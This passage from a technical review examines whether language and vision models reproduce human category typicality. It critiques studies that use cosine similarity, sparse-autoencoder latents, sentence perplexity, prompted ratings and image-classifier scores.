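Familiarity ratings need a separate question, and leaving the category out of it makes people less likely to rate typicality instead. For *Category Exemplar Production Norms for Hong Kong Cantonese*, people rated how often they came across the word for "dog" in daily life, not how often they came across a dog as a kind of pet.

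With photographs, sharpness, size and hidden parts can affect the score. Researchers should show people the same pictures the model receives, at the same resolution, and use several pictures of each kind of bird. Asking separately how clearly the animal is visible would help to distinguish a poor photograph of a robin from a good photograph of a penguin.

### Differences between people

All these comparisons use the average judgement across people as the target, but that average may not match anyone's concept. Suppose half the population thinks hiking is a sport and darts is not, while the other half thinks the opposite. Both activities get a "yes" share of 50%, although each person counts only one of them as a sport.

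Real answers show a milder version of this pattern. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, had 250 students decide which of 24 items belonged to each of eight categories. They used a statistical model to look for groups of students who ordered the items differently. The model needed only one group for fruit, vegetables and furniture, though its members differed in how strict they were, and two or three groups for each of the other five categories. For sports, the students fell into two groups, of 51% and 49%, that disagreed about whether hiking or darts was more likely to be a sport. For fish, the larger group accepted whales more readily than oysters, and the smaller group did the reverse. The two groups' orders still correlated at 0.91 for sports and 0.73 for fish, so an average describes sports fairly well and fish less well.

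Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, argue that the differences are much larger. They recruited 1,799 people and assigned each a target from ten animals or ten US politicians. A typical question was whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person answered 36 such questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. A clustering model that allowed for this inconsistency found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept among about 100 people. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. A second experiment with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a finch smart?", found 6 to 11 versions.

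Marti and colleagues give the average reliability between people as 50%, with a range from 33% to 62% across concepts, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%, so the reported reliabilities, which go as low as 33%, cannot be plain rates of agreement. People also answered each question twice in the same session, so they may have remembered their first answers. If they did, the noise level in the clustering model was too low, and the model may have found too many versions. The questions were about similarity and features, so the results do not directly show how much people differ on typicality.

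People were also poor judges of how many others shared their view. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them over most of the range, even when hardly anyone did. Asking people to predict disagreement is therefore not a reliable substitute for asking many people, which matters for CIFAR-10S because its annotators had to consider how 100 other workers might respond.

A high noise ceiling does not rule out such differences. If two groups of raters with different criteria are equally common, random halves of a large sample will contain nearly the same mix of the two, so their average ratings will agree almost perfectly. Rosch's correlations of 0.97 are therefore compatible with participants holding several versions of a concept.

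One person does not always keep to the same version either. When Verheyen and colleagues applied the same kind of grouping to their two sessions, 73% of the students changed groups in at least one of six categories. Someone may think of fish as a zoologist does on one day and as a cook does on another. Researchers can reduce this variation by stating the intended sense in the question. If stable groups remain, researchers can compare the model with each group separately. A score that correlates at 0.9 with one group's order and 0.5 with the other's has captured only one of the two criteria. A single correlation with the overall average would hide this difference.

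## Do language models reproduce human typicality?

HyperLex, which Ivan Vulić and colleagues released in 2016, was an early large test of graded categories for language technology. Hundreds of English speakers rated 2,616 word pairs by answering "To what degree is X a type of Y?" Scores from the programs of the time matched these ratings far less closely than people's ratings matched one another. The question is about membership, but nearly everyone accepts that a penguin is a type of bird, so a lower rating for the penguin would probably reflect its typicality. More recent tests use the typicality ratings of the 1970s.

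### Similarity to the category word

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised the ratings from Rosch's 1973 and 1975 studies and McCloskey and Glucksberg's 1978 study, a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the ratings with more than 40 models that have between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The comparison leaves out closed models such as GPT-5, whose activations outsiders cannot read.

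The researchers took two kinds of embedding from each model. A static embedding is the list of numbers that the input layer stores for a word, regardless of context. A contextual embedding is the set of activations that a later layer computes for the word in a particular sentence, here "This is a robin."

The researchers first tested whether the embeddings separate categories. They used the k-means algorithm to sort the items into as many clusters as there are human categories, then measured the match with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole sentence at once, while most recent language models are decoders,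 which predict each word from the words before it.

The figures for static embeddings are less certain. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but an appendix lists 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.1 for many decoders. A later replication found 0.06 to 0.12 for eight decoders, which agrees with the appendix. Most of the category structure in decoders therefore seems to arise when the model processes the word in a sentence.

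Shani and colleagues tested typicality by calculating the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlating these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations for a few of the models. The "best layer" is the layer that separated the categories best.

| Model | Embedding | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
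|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (2013) | Static | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | Static | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | Best layer | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | Static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large | Best layer | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | Static | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B | Best layer | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

On Rosch's 1975 items, 27 of the 33 models in the static comparison had a correlation below 0.2 with human typicality ratings. Word2Vec, which gives every word a single vector based on the words that occur near it, did better than every decoder. Noise in the ratings cannot explain the low correlations, since Rosch's average ratings were almost perfectly reliable.

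Shani and colleagues also describe a trade-off, in which the layers that best separate categories are the ones that least preserve typicality. Dorszewski and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned vision models had more convex categories but did not agree more with people. In Shani and colleagues' results, the drop in correlation with human typicality is large for BERT-large and CLIP but much less consistent for the other models. Among the 30 models with results for both kinds of embedding, the correlation on the 1975 items fell for 15, rose for 13 and stayed the same for two.

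### Does the cosine measure typicality?

A low correlation could mean that a model has no information about typicality, or that the cosine with the category word fails to extract it. Several details of the test make the second explanation plausible.

The correlations appear to combine all the categories in a dataset. For the 552 items from 1975, the paper marks correlations as significant from about 0.084 upward, which is the cut-off for a single correlation over all 552 items. Combining categories can hide how well a model matches people's ratings within each one. For example, people might give three birds the same three ratings as three weapons. If a model ranks the items in each category as people do, but its cosines are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the birds and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the weapons, the correlation is 1 within each category but only 0.48 over all six items.

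The paper also describes its measure inconsistently. The text describes a cosine with the category's name, but the table captions describe a cosine with the centre of the category's items, which is closer to Hampton's idea of a prototype. The captions also say that higher human scores mean less typical items, which would make a positive correlation a sign of disagreement. Shani and colleagues treat positive values as agreement, so they presumably reversed the ratings first.

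Even when calculated correctly, the similarity between two word embeddings may not measure typicality, because words can have similar embeddings when they occur in the same texts. "Nest" may be closer to "bird" than "cassowary" is, although a nest is not a bird. Many words also have several senses that share one static embedding. The benchmark's words have a median of two senses in a standard dictionary database, and "saw" has 28. Shani and colleagues consider such ambiguity too rare to explain their results.

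Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem with foods. Llama 3 ranked tastes much better after training brought descriptions closer to their examples. The embeddings of "bird" and "robin" may also be in different parts of the space.

The cosine captures some typicality in some models, as the results for Word2Vec show. A low value for Llama therefore reflects how its embeddings are arranged, but it doesn't establish that Llama lacks information about typicality.

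### The compression argument

Shani and colleagues explain the low correlations by a difference in goals. In their view, language models compress the world into statistically efficient categories, while people keep less efficient ones because these preserve detail that is useful for reasoning. They measure efficiency with a score L, where lower is better:

L = [log<sub>2</sub> N − (1/N) Σ<sub>c</sub> n<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> n<sub>c</sub>] + β × distortion

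N is the number of items and n<sub>c</sub> is the number in group c. The part in brackets is the complexity, the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, and β is the weight on distortion, which the researchers set to 1. Putting all the items in one group gives no complexity but a lot of distortion, and putting each item in its own group does the reverse. In every model, the k-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories.

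This result is almost unavoidable. Calculating distortion requires coordinates, and people's categories have none, so the comparison has to place them in a model's embedding space. The k-means algorithm is designed to minimize distortion in that same space. Suppose, for example, that an embedding has one dimension, with the robin at 0, the chicken at 1, the penguin at 4 and the trout at 5.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
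|---|---|---|---|
| Human: robin, chicken, penguin / trout | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| K-means: robin, chicken / penguin, trout | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The k-means grouping is more "efficient" because it puts the penguin with the trout. Its advantage reflects a mismatch between the embedding and the human category. Almost any set of points, including random ones, would give the same result, so it is not evidence that training favours compression.

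The formula also leaves out typicality. It represents human categories only as lists of members, so the score would be the same if people considered the penguin the most typical bird. The claim that human categories preserve more detail therefore does not follow from L. L also did not predict how well 13 models answered a standard set of exam questions (r = −0.20, not significant).

The correlations with typicality do not depend on this explanation. They are evidence about one method of reading a model, and researchers can test whether another method produces stronger correlations.

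### Overlap between sets of active latents

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to stand for one concept. If "robin" shares more latents with "bird" than "penguin" does, counting shared latents might reveal the typicality that cosine similarity misses. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this on the same benchmark in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, using eight language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and several SAEs for each model.

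They put each word into "This is a ..." and listed the latents active on that word. They measured the similarity between an item and its category with the Jaccard index, the number of latents active for both divided by the number active for at least one. If "robin" activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and "bird" activates 3, 4, 5 and 6, the index is 2/6, or 0.33.

The sets of latents separated categories about as well as the ordinary activations did, or somewhat worse. For Gemma 3 270M, the best layer reached an AMI of 0.47 with cosines and between 0.38 and 0.46 with latents, depending on the autoencoder. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 0.43 with cosines and 0.30 with latents. For the two largest Gemma models, some autoencoders scored slightly higher than the cosines.

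For typicality, Bolik and colleagues avoided pooling by calculating a separate correlation for each category. The correlations fluctuated around zero in every model and with every autoencoder. Some fluctuation is expected in small categories, since an unrelated ranking of 25 items gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.2. But if the measure tracked typicality, most categories would have correlations above zero. The cosines of ordinary activations did no better, so pooling was not obscuring a good ranking within categories in these decoders. The study did not include Word2Vec or BERT, so the question remains open for those models.

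The latent rankings correlated with the cosine-similarity rankings from the same layer. Counting latents therefore mainly recovers the model's own similarities, which differ from human typicality judgments.

This test ignores how strongly each latent activates, which matters particularly for graded concepts. Bolik and colleagues count a latent as active if its value is above zero, however small. Suppose "robin" and "penguin" both activate the same latents, for feathers, wings and flight, but the flight latent is at 5 for the robin and 0.1 for the penguin. Their sets of active latents are identical, so both birds get the same similarity to "bird". The results are evidence against set overlap as a measure of typicality, but the experiment did not test whether activation strength follows typicality.

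The Jaccard index also penalises concepts that have many specific latents. A latent that responds only to robins enlarges the robin's set but not its overlap with "bird", so a familiar animal with many such latents can be rated less similar to its category than an obscure animal.

### What an adjective does to a noun

In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues tested whether the sets behave like lists of properties. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the latents of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They built 200 sequences by placing up to five adjectives, such as those for colour, size or condition, before a noun, and compared the latents active on the noun.

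Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents disappeared. The loss grew with the number of adjectives, though more slowly after the second, and was often larger in later layers. If 30% disappear, the Jaccard index between the noun's earlier and later sets is at most 0.7. A difference between a robin and a penguin would have to be large to be distinguishable from changes of this size.

When the researchers built artificial inputs by adding up known concepts, sufficiently wide autoencoders kept nearly all the expected latents. The loss of latents in real models must therefore come from something the artificial data leave out. Latents for specific combinations may replace more general ones, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the losses were similar in autoencoders designed to reduce such replacement. Overlap between the directions of different latents also seems too weak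 to account for the loss.

Part of the loss may come from counting each latent as either active or inactive. A latent that drops from just above the threshold to just below it counts as lost, even if its value has hardly changed. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. Of these, around 80% were close to zero at the noun when they disappeared, and only a few were strongly negative. Comparing activation strengths would show how much of the noun's representation really disappears.

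The experiment compares the latents with the intuition that a shovel "should not become less of a shovel because it is yellow". This is reasonable for category membership, but typicality can change. Most shovels aren't yellow, so people may consider a yellow one a poorer example. A graded representation should therefore change a little when an adjective makes an item less typical. Researchers would need people's ratings of the same phrases to find out whether the latents change too much.

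### Which sentence is more probable?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, which gives researchers another way to study it. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to study 187 everyday Italian categories, such as "dog" and "glass". They asked 365 Italian speakers to list as many types of each as they could. For each category, they then compared the types people produced most and least readily, considering only those that at least 10% of participants had named. For "glass", the pair was a glass tumbler and a shot glass.

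The models' task was to give the better score to the sentence with the more available type, as in "A glass tumbler is a type of glass". The score was perplexity:

exp(−(1/N) Σ<sub>n</sub> ln p<sub>n</sub>)

Here p<sub>n</sub> is the probability the model gave to the nth of the N words or word fragments. A text of two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A sentence with lower perplexity is more predictable to the model.

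The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right for 73% of the categories with up to five types, 68% of those with six to ten, and 61% of those with more, or roughly 63% overall. Most of the smaller models were closer to the 50% expected from guessing, and some fell below it. Accuracy was generally higher when people's preference between the two types was clearer. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 59% for the narrowest gaps in availability to 70% for the widest.

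The models were much better at identifying categories. Given up to ten types, such as several kinds of fir, they picked the right one of the 187 categories 84% to 98% of the time, using the same perplexity score. Accuracy was this high partly because many names contain the category word, as "Christmas fir" does. For the 12 broader categories, such as plants and vehicles, accuracy dropped to between 38% and 64%.

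Perplexity reflects word frequency as well as typicality. "A Labrador is a type of dog" may have low perplexity simply because "Labrador" is a common word. A fairer score would use only the probability of "dog" after "A Labrador is a type of". Frequency is unlikely to explain all of the models' behavior, though. When Pedrotti and colleagues asked the models to list types of dog, five models placed the bulldog among their most available answers, even though "bulldog" is rarer in Italian text than "chihuahua", which people named more readily.

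Availability also differs from typicality. People usually think of typical members first, but they can also think of a familiar member that they would rate as a mediocre example. The study therefore shows that language models are modestly sensitive to which members come to people's minds, and typicality probably accounts for part of this. Pedrotti and colleagues mention an earlier English-language study by Misra and colleagues (2021) that used sentences in a similar way, compared the results with typicality ratings, and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.41.

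### Reading features and definitions

Agreement is much stronger when researchers give the model a fuller description of a concept and ask a narrower question about it. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used descriptions instead of single words. They showed Llama 3 70B example descriptions paired with the words they define, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, the model gave exactly the expected word 89% of the time. The researchers used the internal representation from which the model predicted the word as its representation of the concept.

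These representations predicted human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals rated for speed. The median Spearman correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. Allowing for noise in the human ratings raised the median to 0.87. The weakest correlation was for the age of clothing.

These ratings measure intensity, so the study doesn't test typicality. It does show that a decoder can contain graded information that closely follows people's judgements, so a low cosine similarity may not mean the information is missing.

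Similarity scores from the same representations also correlated better with people's ratings of 999 word pairs, at 0.78 against 0.46 for an older set of word embeddings. In the odd-one-out task for photographs of objects, the representations matched people's choices 52% of the time, where guessing would give 33% and the noise ceiling was 68%. The model did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. It also assigned about 91% of objects to the right category by comparing them with category prototypes. A simple next step would be to correlate the distances to those prototypes with typicality ratings, which would test typicality more fairly than the cosine between two bare words.

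Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, tested whether embeddings can capture an individual's concept. They asked 125 people to write short definitions of concepts and converted each definition into a sentence embedding, one list of numbers for the whole text. They then used the embeddings to predict the same person's choices about what the concept applies to. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of 89% set by the consistency of the answers. Accuracy was therefore about a third of the way from chance to the ceiling.

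The choices concern a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, so they are closer to membership than to typicality. The result still matters for typicality tests, because people's different versions of a concept may explain some of the disagreement between a model and an average rating. A definition gives the model some information about which version a person has in mind, although a few written sentences leave out much of that version.

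### Asking for a rating

The most direct method is to ask the model the question Rosch asked her students. In 2023, Gaël Le Mens and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how typical book descriptions were of literary genres and how typical tweets by members of the US Congress were of the Democratic or Republican party. Its ratings agreed with people's at least as well as those of an earlier model that needed training on hundreds of thousands of texts. For ordinary categories, Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to those of human participants, with figures of 0.60 to 0.64, well above those for the cosines and sentence probabilities.

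A prompt can specify whether the model should judge typicality or membership, but cosine similarity cannot separate the two. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can also get a finer rating than a single digit by averaging the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. An ordinal bottleneck averages over its levels in the same way. However, this average also mixes degree with uncertainty.

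Models may also agree with people about typicality simply because their training data included published results. Psychology textbooks routinely use the robin as their example of a typical bird, and Rosch's tables have been in print for fifty years. New data reduce this risk. Pedrotti and colleagues collected their Italian data in 2023 and had not released the data when they tested the models, so the models could not have memorised them.

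A stated rating need not reflect what the model computed before it received the question. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this with models' ratings of their own state rather than ratings of typicality. They asked eight language models during conversations, for example, how happy they were from 0 to 9, and compared the answers with a linear score read from the activations. Where the two were positively and significantly related, the score before the question explained on average 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with nearly 14% for the score at the start of the answer. The question changed the activations considerably.

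Typicality describes people's categories, not the model's state, so these numbers don't apply to the model, but the order of events does. A model can process "This is a robin" without working out how typical a bird the robin is. It may do that only when prompted, by combining information about robins, other birds and the way people talk about them. The embedding of "robin" would then contain the information needed for a typicality judgement, but not the judgement itself.

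### Stated typicality and similarity scores

| Reading | Human data | Agreement | Quantity in the human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the category word | Classic ratings | Below 0.2 for most models, up to 0.53 | Typicality |
| Overlap of active latents | Classic ratings | Around 0 within categories | Typicality |
| Perplexity of a sentence | Most and least available types | About 63% for the best model (chance: 50%) | Availability |
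| Representation from a description | Ratings of features | Median of 0.82 | Intensity |
| Embedding of a person's definition | That person's choices | 63% (chance: 50%) | Membership |
| Requested rating | Typicality ratings | 0.60 to 0.64 | Typicality |

Of the model measures that researchers have compared with human typicality ratings, only the ratings that models give when asked agree with people reasonably well. A model's ratings can therefore probably reflect typicality that its similarity scores do not. The evidence doesn't prove this, because the ratings came from ChatGPT and the similarity scores from open models, so the difference could come from the models as well as the method.

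A direct test would use one open model and the benchmark's 1,049 items. Researchers would ask the model to rate each item's typicality, calculate the item's cosine and the strengths of its latents, and correlate each measure with people's ratings within every category. They could then fit a direction to the human ratings in some categories, as Graziani and colleagues did with measurements of cell nuclei, and check whether it ranks items in the remaining categories as people do. If it did, the model's activations would contain typicality in a form that the cosine does not measure. If only the requested ratings agreed with people's, the model would more likely be working out typicality in response to the question.

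## Do image models reproduce human typicality?

An image classifier computes a score for every category it has learned, which researchers can compare with people's typicality ratings of the same photographs. These comparisons involve two kinds of typicality. One photograph may be a better example of a banana than another, and robins as a kind may be better examples of birds than penguins.

### Typical bananas and typical teapots

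In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (2015), Lake, Zaremba and colleagues ran an early test with single photographs. They used eight categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures: banana, bathtub, coffee mug, envelope, pillow, soap dispenser, table lamp and teapot. For each category they found 16 new photographs that varied as widely as possible. Thirty people rated from 1 to 7 how well each photograph fitted their idea or image of the category.

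The three networks tested, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories but had not been trained on typicality ratings. Lake and colleagues used each network's probability for the right category as its typicality score and calculated the Spearman correlation with human ratings for each category. The average correlations were 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. Averaging the three networks' predictions gave 0.71, while a classifier using older, hand-designed image features reached 0.28. The ratings from random halves of the human raters had a correlation of 0.92.

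Sixteen photographs are too few for firm conclusions about one category, because correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 items have a standard deviation of about 0.26. The three networks' correlations for teapots, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.38, therefore mean little individually. The averages over eight categories are much more reliable, though the photographs were deliberately varied, which made them easier to rank than ordinary ones.

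Some of the disagreements have plausible causes. People rated a spotless yellow banana above a greenish plantain and a spotted banana, while OverFeat rated all three about equally. Lake and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the photographs with an ideal banana, which few real bananas match. People also rated bed pillows above decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat did the opposite, perhaps because its training data contained few bed pillows. In other cases the network misclassified the object, for example labelling a red bathtub as a dining table. A low score then reflects the misclassification rather than how typical the bathtub is.

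### Three numbers for one photograph

Lake and colleagues also compared different ways to compute a typicality score from the same network. Let x be the activations in the last layer before the output, and w<sub>j</sub> the weights for class j.

- The raw class score is y<sub>j</sub> = w<sub>j</sub> · x, which has no upper limit.
- The class probability is e<sup>y<sub>j</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>y<sub>k</sub></sup>, where the sum runs over all the classes.
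- The closeness to the class average is the cosine between x and the average activations of the class's training photographs.

All three matched people's ratings about equally well in this test. Average correlations were 0.65 to 0.69 for the raw scores and 0.67 for closeness to the class average in both networks the researchers tried it on. The three can still differ, as in this invented example of a network with only two classes.

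| Photograph | Raw score for "bird" | Raw score for "aeroplane" | Probability of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 22 | 2 | 0.999999998 |
| Chicken | 20 | 2 | 0.99999998 |
| Penguin | 14 | 2 | 0.999994 |
| Distant gull | 14 | 13 | 0.73 |

The robin and the penguin are 8 points apart in raw score, but their probabilities differ by less than 0.00001. Both probabilities are saturated: they are so close to 1 that a higher raw score can hardly increase them. Exact arithmetic would preserve their order, and a rank correlation could still detect it. But many networks calculate with 32-bit numbers, which round the robin's and the chicken's probabilities to exactly 1. A person who reads "100%" for all three birds cannot tell which is the best example.

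Training on yes-or-no labels encourages this saturation because it pushes the probability assigned to every clear bird towards 1. The class probability likely predicted human typicality ratings well in Lake and colleagues' test because the photographs varied enough to include some that the networks classified with less certainty.

The class probability also depends on the competing classes. The gull has the same raw score for "bird" as the penguin but a much lower probability, because from a distance it also resembles an aeroplane. This dependence may be an advantage for measuring typicality, since typical members of a category share fewer attributes with other categories.

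Raw scores keep the differences among clear members, but their level is partly arbitrary. If both of the robin's scores rose by 5, the probability and the training error would stay the same. Training therefore determines how far the "bird" score exceeds the "aeroplane" score for each photograph, but constrains their overall level less. A difference between two photographs' raw "bird" scores can partly reflect that arbitrary level.

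The raw score also favours extreme cases over central ones, as the distance along a concept activation vector does. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) defines typicality this way, placing the most typical members at the far end of an axis. It objects to averaged prototypes because calculating one requires first knowing how far each object belongs to the category. An ImageNet average avoids the need for this knowledge by counting every labelled photograph equally. Closeness to that average is still the nearest of the three measures to Hampton's account of typicality as similarity to a prototype, provided that the network's distances resemble people's sense of similarity.

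### What reweighting changed

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, measured that resemblance. They collected six sets of 120 photographs, with 7,140 possible pairs in each set, and obtained ten ratings of similarity for every pair. Their model calculated the similarity of photographs i and j from the network's activations f as

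s<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> f<sub>ik</sub> f<sub>jk</sub>

The researchers first set every weight w<sub>k</sub> to 1, then fitted the weights to people's ratings. Fitting lets some activations count for more than others without retraining the network. The table gives the share of variation in human ratings that the best network, VGG, explained.

| Photographs | Reliability of the ratings | Original activations | Reweighted, tested on new pairs | Reweighted, tested on new photographs |
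|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 90% | 58% | 84% | 74% |
| Automobiles | 83% | 51% | 79% | 58% |
| Various | 70% | 37% | 72% | 54% |
| Vegetables | 62% | 27% | 52% | 35% |
| Fruits | 57% | 27% | 53% | 36% |
| Furniture | 65% | 19% | 67% | 35% |

In the test on new pairs, a photograph could appear in both the fitting and test data if it was paired with a different photograph each time. The stricter test kept all test photographs out of the fitting data. The average share explained rose from 37% to 68% in the first test but only to 49% in the second, so less than half of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar photographs.

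The original activations missed much of the way people group animals into families, and reweighting restored most of that structure. However, the weights did not transfer well from one set to another. Weights fitted to fruits explained only 14% of the variation for animals, compared with 58% for the original activations. Fitting a single set of weights to all six sets raised the share explained from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report success for sets they left out of the fitting, but their figure for fruits (63%) is higher than the 53% they achieved by fitting weights to fruits, so it is hard to accept as a test on fruits alone.

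In a second experiment, 2,880 participants learned to sort new photographs into groups that the researchers had formed from the model's similarities. They learned groups based on the reweighted activations more easily than groups based on the original ones.

In AlexNet, agreement with people's similarity ratings rose with depth up to the last hidden layer, then dropped at the class probabilities. The drop is consistent with the probabilities discarding differences that people notice, though part of it may come from reducing 4,096 activations to 1,000 outputs.

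A good match on similarity would not establish a match on typicality, since people may agree with a model about which two fruits are alike but disagree about which one is the best example. On similarity, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, found that networks explained people's judgements no better than simpler models based on categories.

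### One average or a thousand examples

Cognitive psychologists have long disagreed about whether people compare a new item with one prototype per category or with many remembered examples, called exemplars. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, tested both ideas on the CIFAR-10H votes. Their prototype models measure the distance between a photograph's features y and the category's average μ as

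d = Σ<sub>k</sub> (y<sub>k</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub>)² / σ<sub>k</sub>²

and convert it into a similarity, e<sup>−d</sup>. The probability of choosing a category then depends on its similarity relative to the other nine. A small σ<sub>k</sub> makes differences on feature k count heavily. The simplest version gives all features the same σ, the linear version learns one set of values for all categories, and the quadratic version learns a separate set for each category. The exemplar model instead adds up a photograph's similarity to each of the roughly 1,000 members of a category.

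The learned weights can change which image is closest to the average bird photograph. Suppose a robin in a kitchen differs from that average by 0 in shape and 2 in background, while a bat in a tree differs by 1 in shape and 0 in background. If both weights are 1, the squared distances are 4 and 1, so the bat is closer. If the background weight is 0.1 instead, they are 0.4 and 1, so the robin is closer.

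The choice of features affected the fit much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Activations from AlexNet and DenseNet, both trained on labelled photographs, predicted people's votes well. Raw pixels, hand-designed features and activations from a network trained without labels predicted them poorly. With the same features, the linear and quadratic prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model. The best prototype model also predicted people's second most common answer 3% more often than the network's probabilities did, and the improvement was largest for photographs on which people disagreed.

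Battleday and colleagues claimed in a 2019 preprint that prototype models outperform exemplar models, but in the published paper they claim only that prototype models can perform comparably. Their simulations suggest that this is because of the number of features. When there are few, an exemplar model, which stores every example, can learn category boundaries that a prototype model cannot, but with hundreds of features there are so many ways to separate the categories that simple boundaries may be enough. DenseNet and AlexNet representations also suit prototype models because training arranges the categories so that flat boundaries can separate them, though prototype models also performed comparably on raw pixels.

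An explanation can therefore describe a category by a single prototype, leaving out the other examples, without necessarily losing accuracy. The average alone is not enough, however, because the simplest prototype model, which has no learned feature weights, fitted people's choices consistently worse than the networks' own probabilities. The better models needed weights learned from human answers, so an explanation would also have to specify which differences from the prototype count. *This looks like what?* (2025) identifies the same gap in networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored prototypes. A user who sees a high similarity score cannot tell whether it refers to colour, shape or both.

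The support for prototypes comes from the CIFAR-10H votes, however, which are a poor measure of typicality, and typicality may follow a different pattern.

### From photographs to kinds of object

Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, tested the second kind of typicality, for example how typical robins are of birds. They selected 27 of the 70 categories in a recent American collection, in which 250 people had named as many members of each category as they could in 30 seconds. Each member's typicality score was the share of people who named it. The data therefore measure availability rather than typicality, as in Pedrotti and colleagues' Italian study.

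The language models included Word2Vec, GloVe, RoBERTa, XLNet, MiniLM, MPNet, several sizes of T5 and an embedding model from OpenAI. The vision models ranged from AlexNet and VGG19 to vision transformers, a newer design, and all were trained on ImageNet. Vemuri and colleagues collected photographs of each item from an image search, replaced most backgrounds with white, and averaged the activations for each item. They scored each item by its cosine similarity to the average of all items in its category, then calculated a Spearman correlation within each category.

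| Model | What the cosine or score compares | Average correlation over 27 categories |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, the best language model | Item's name with the average of the names | 0.43 |
| ViT-Huge, the best vision model | Item's photographs with the average of the photographs | 0.15 |
| CLIP | Item's name with the category's name | 0.41 |
| CLIP | Item's photographs with the average of the photographs | 0.27 |
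| CLIP | Item's photographs with the category's name | 0.10 |
| MiniLM and AlexNet combined | Weighted sum of the two models' cosines | 0.50 |

The language models' correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.43 and the vision models' from 0.01 to 0.15. The paper gives overall means of 0.26 and 0.04, but the values in its tables average about 0.33 and 0.07. By either set of means, the language models matched human typicality much more closely. Newer vision models had little advantage, since AlexNet, the oldest one, reached 0.14.

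The combined result is weaker evidence than it appears. Vemuri and colleagues fitted a separate weighted sum for each category and describe no test on items left out of the fit. As they acknowledge, adding a predictor never makes such a fit worse. In a category with 20 items, adding a column of random numbers to a model that correlates at 0.43 would raise the correlation to about 0.48 on average. The pair with AlexNet was also the best of the many pairs they tried. Most of the rise to 0.50 could therefore be due to chance, and only a test on new items could show whether pictures add information that words lack.

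Bottleneck models that rely on CLIP compare a photograph with a phrase. Of the four comparisons Vemuri and colleagues tried with CLIP, this one had the lowest correlation with human typicality. Comparing images with other images gave a higher correlation, so the low value may come from the way CLIP relates pictures to words. Joining the text and image embeddings did as well as using text alone (0.41).

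The two studies made different comparisons, so the gap between 0.67 in Lake and colleagues' study and 0.15 here does not mean that vision models have got worse. Lake and colleagues asked about the photographs themselves and used categories the networks had learned to name. Vemuri and colleagues compared photographs with how often people named a word, and ImageNet training has classes for many kinds of bird but none for "bird". The correlation also depends on which photographs represent an item. When Vemuri and colleagues used one random photograph per bird with VGG19, it varied from −0.25 to 0.47 over 100 trials, while averaging several photographs gave 0.24.

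### Newer models on clear members

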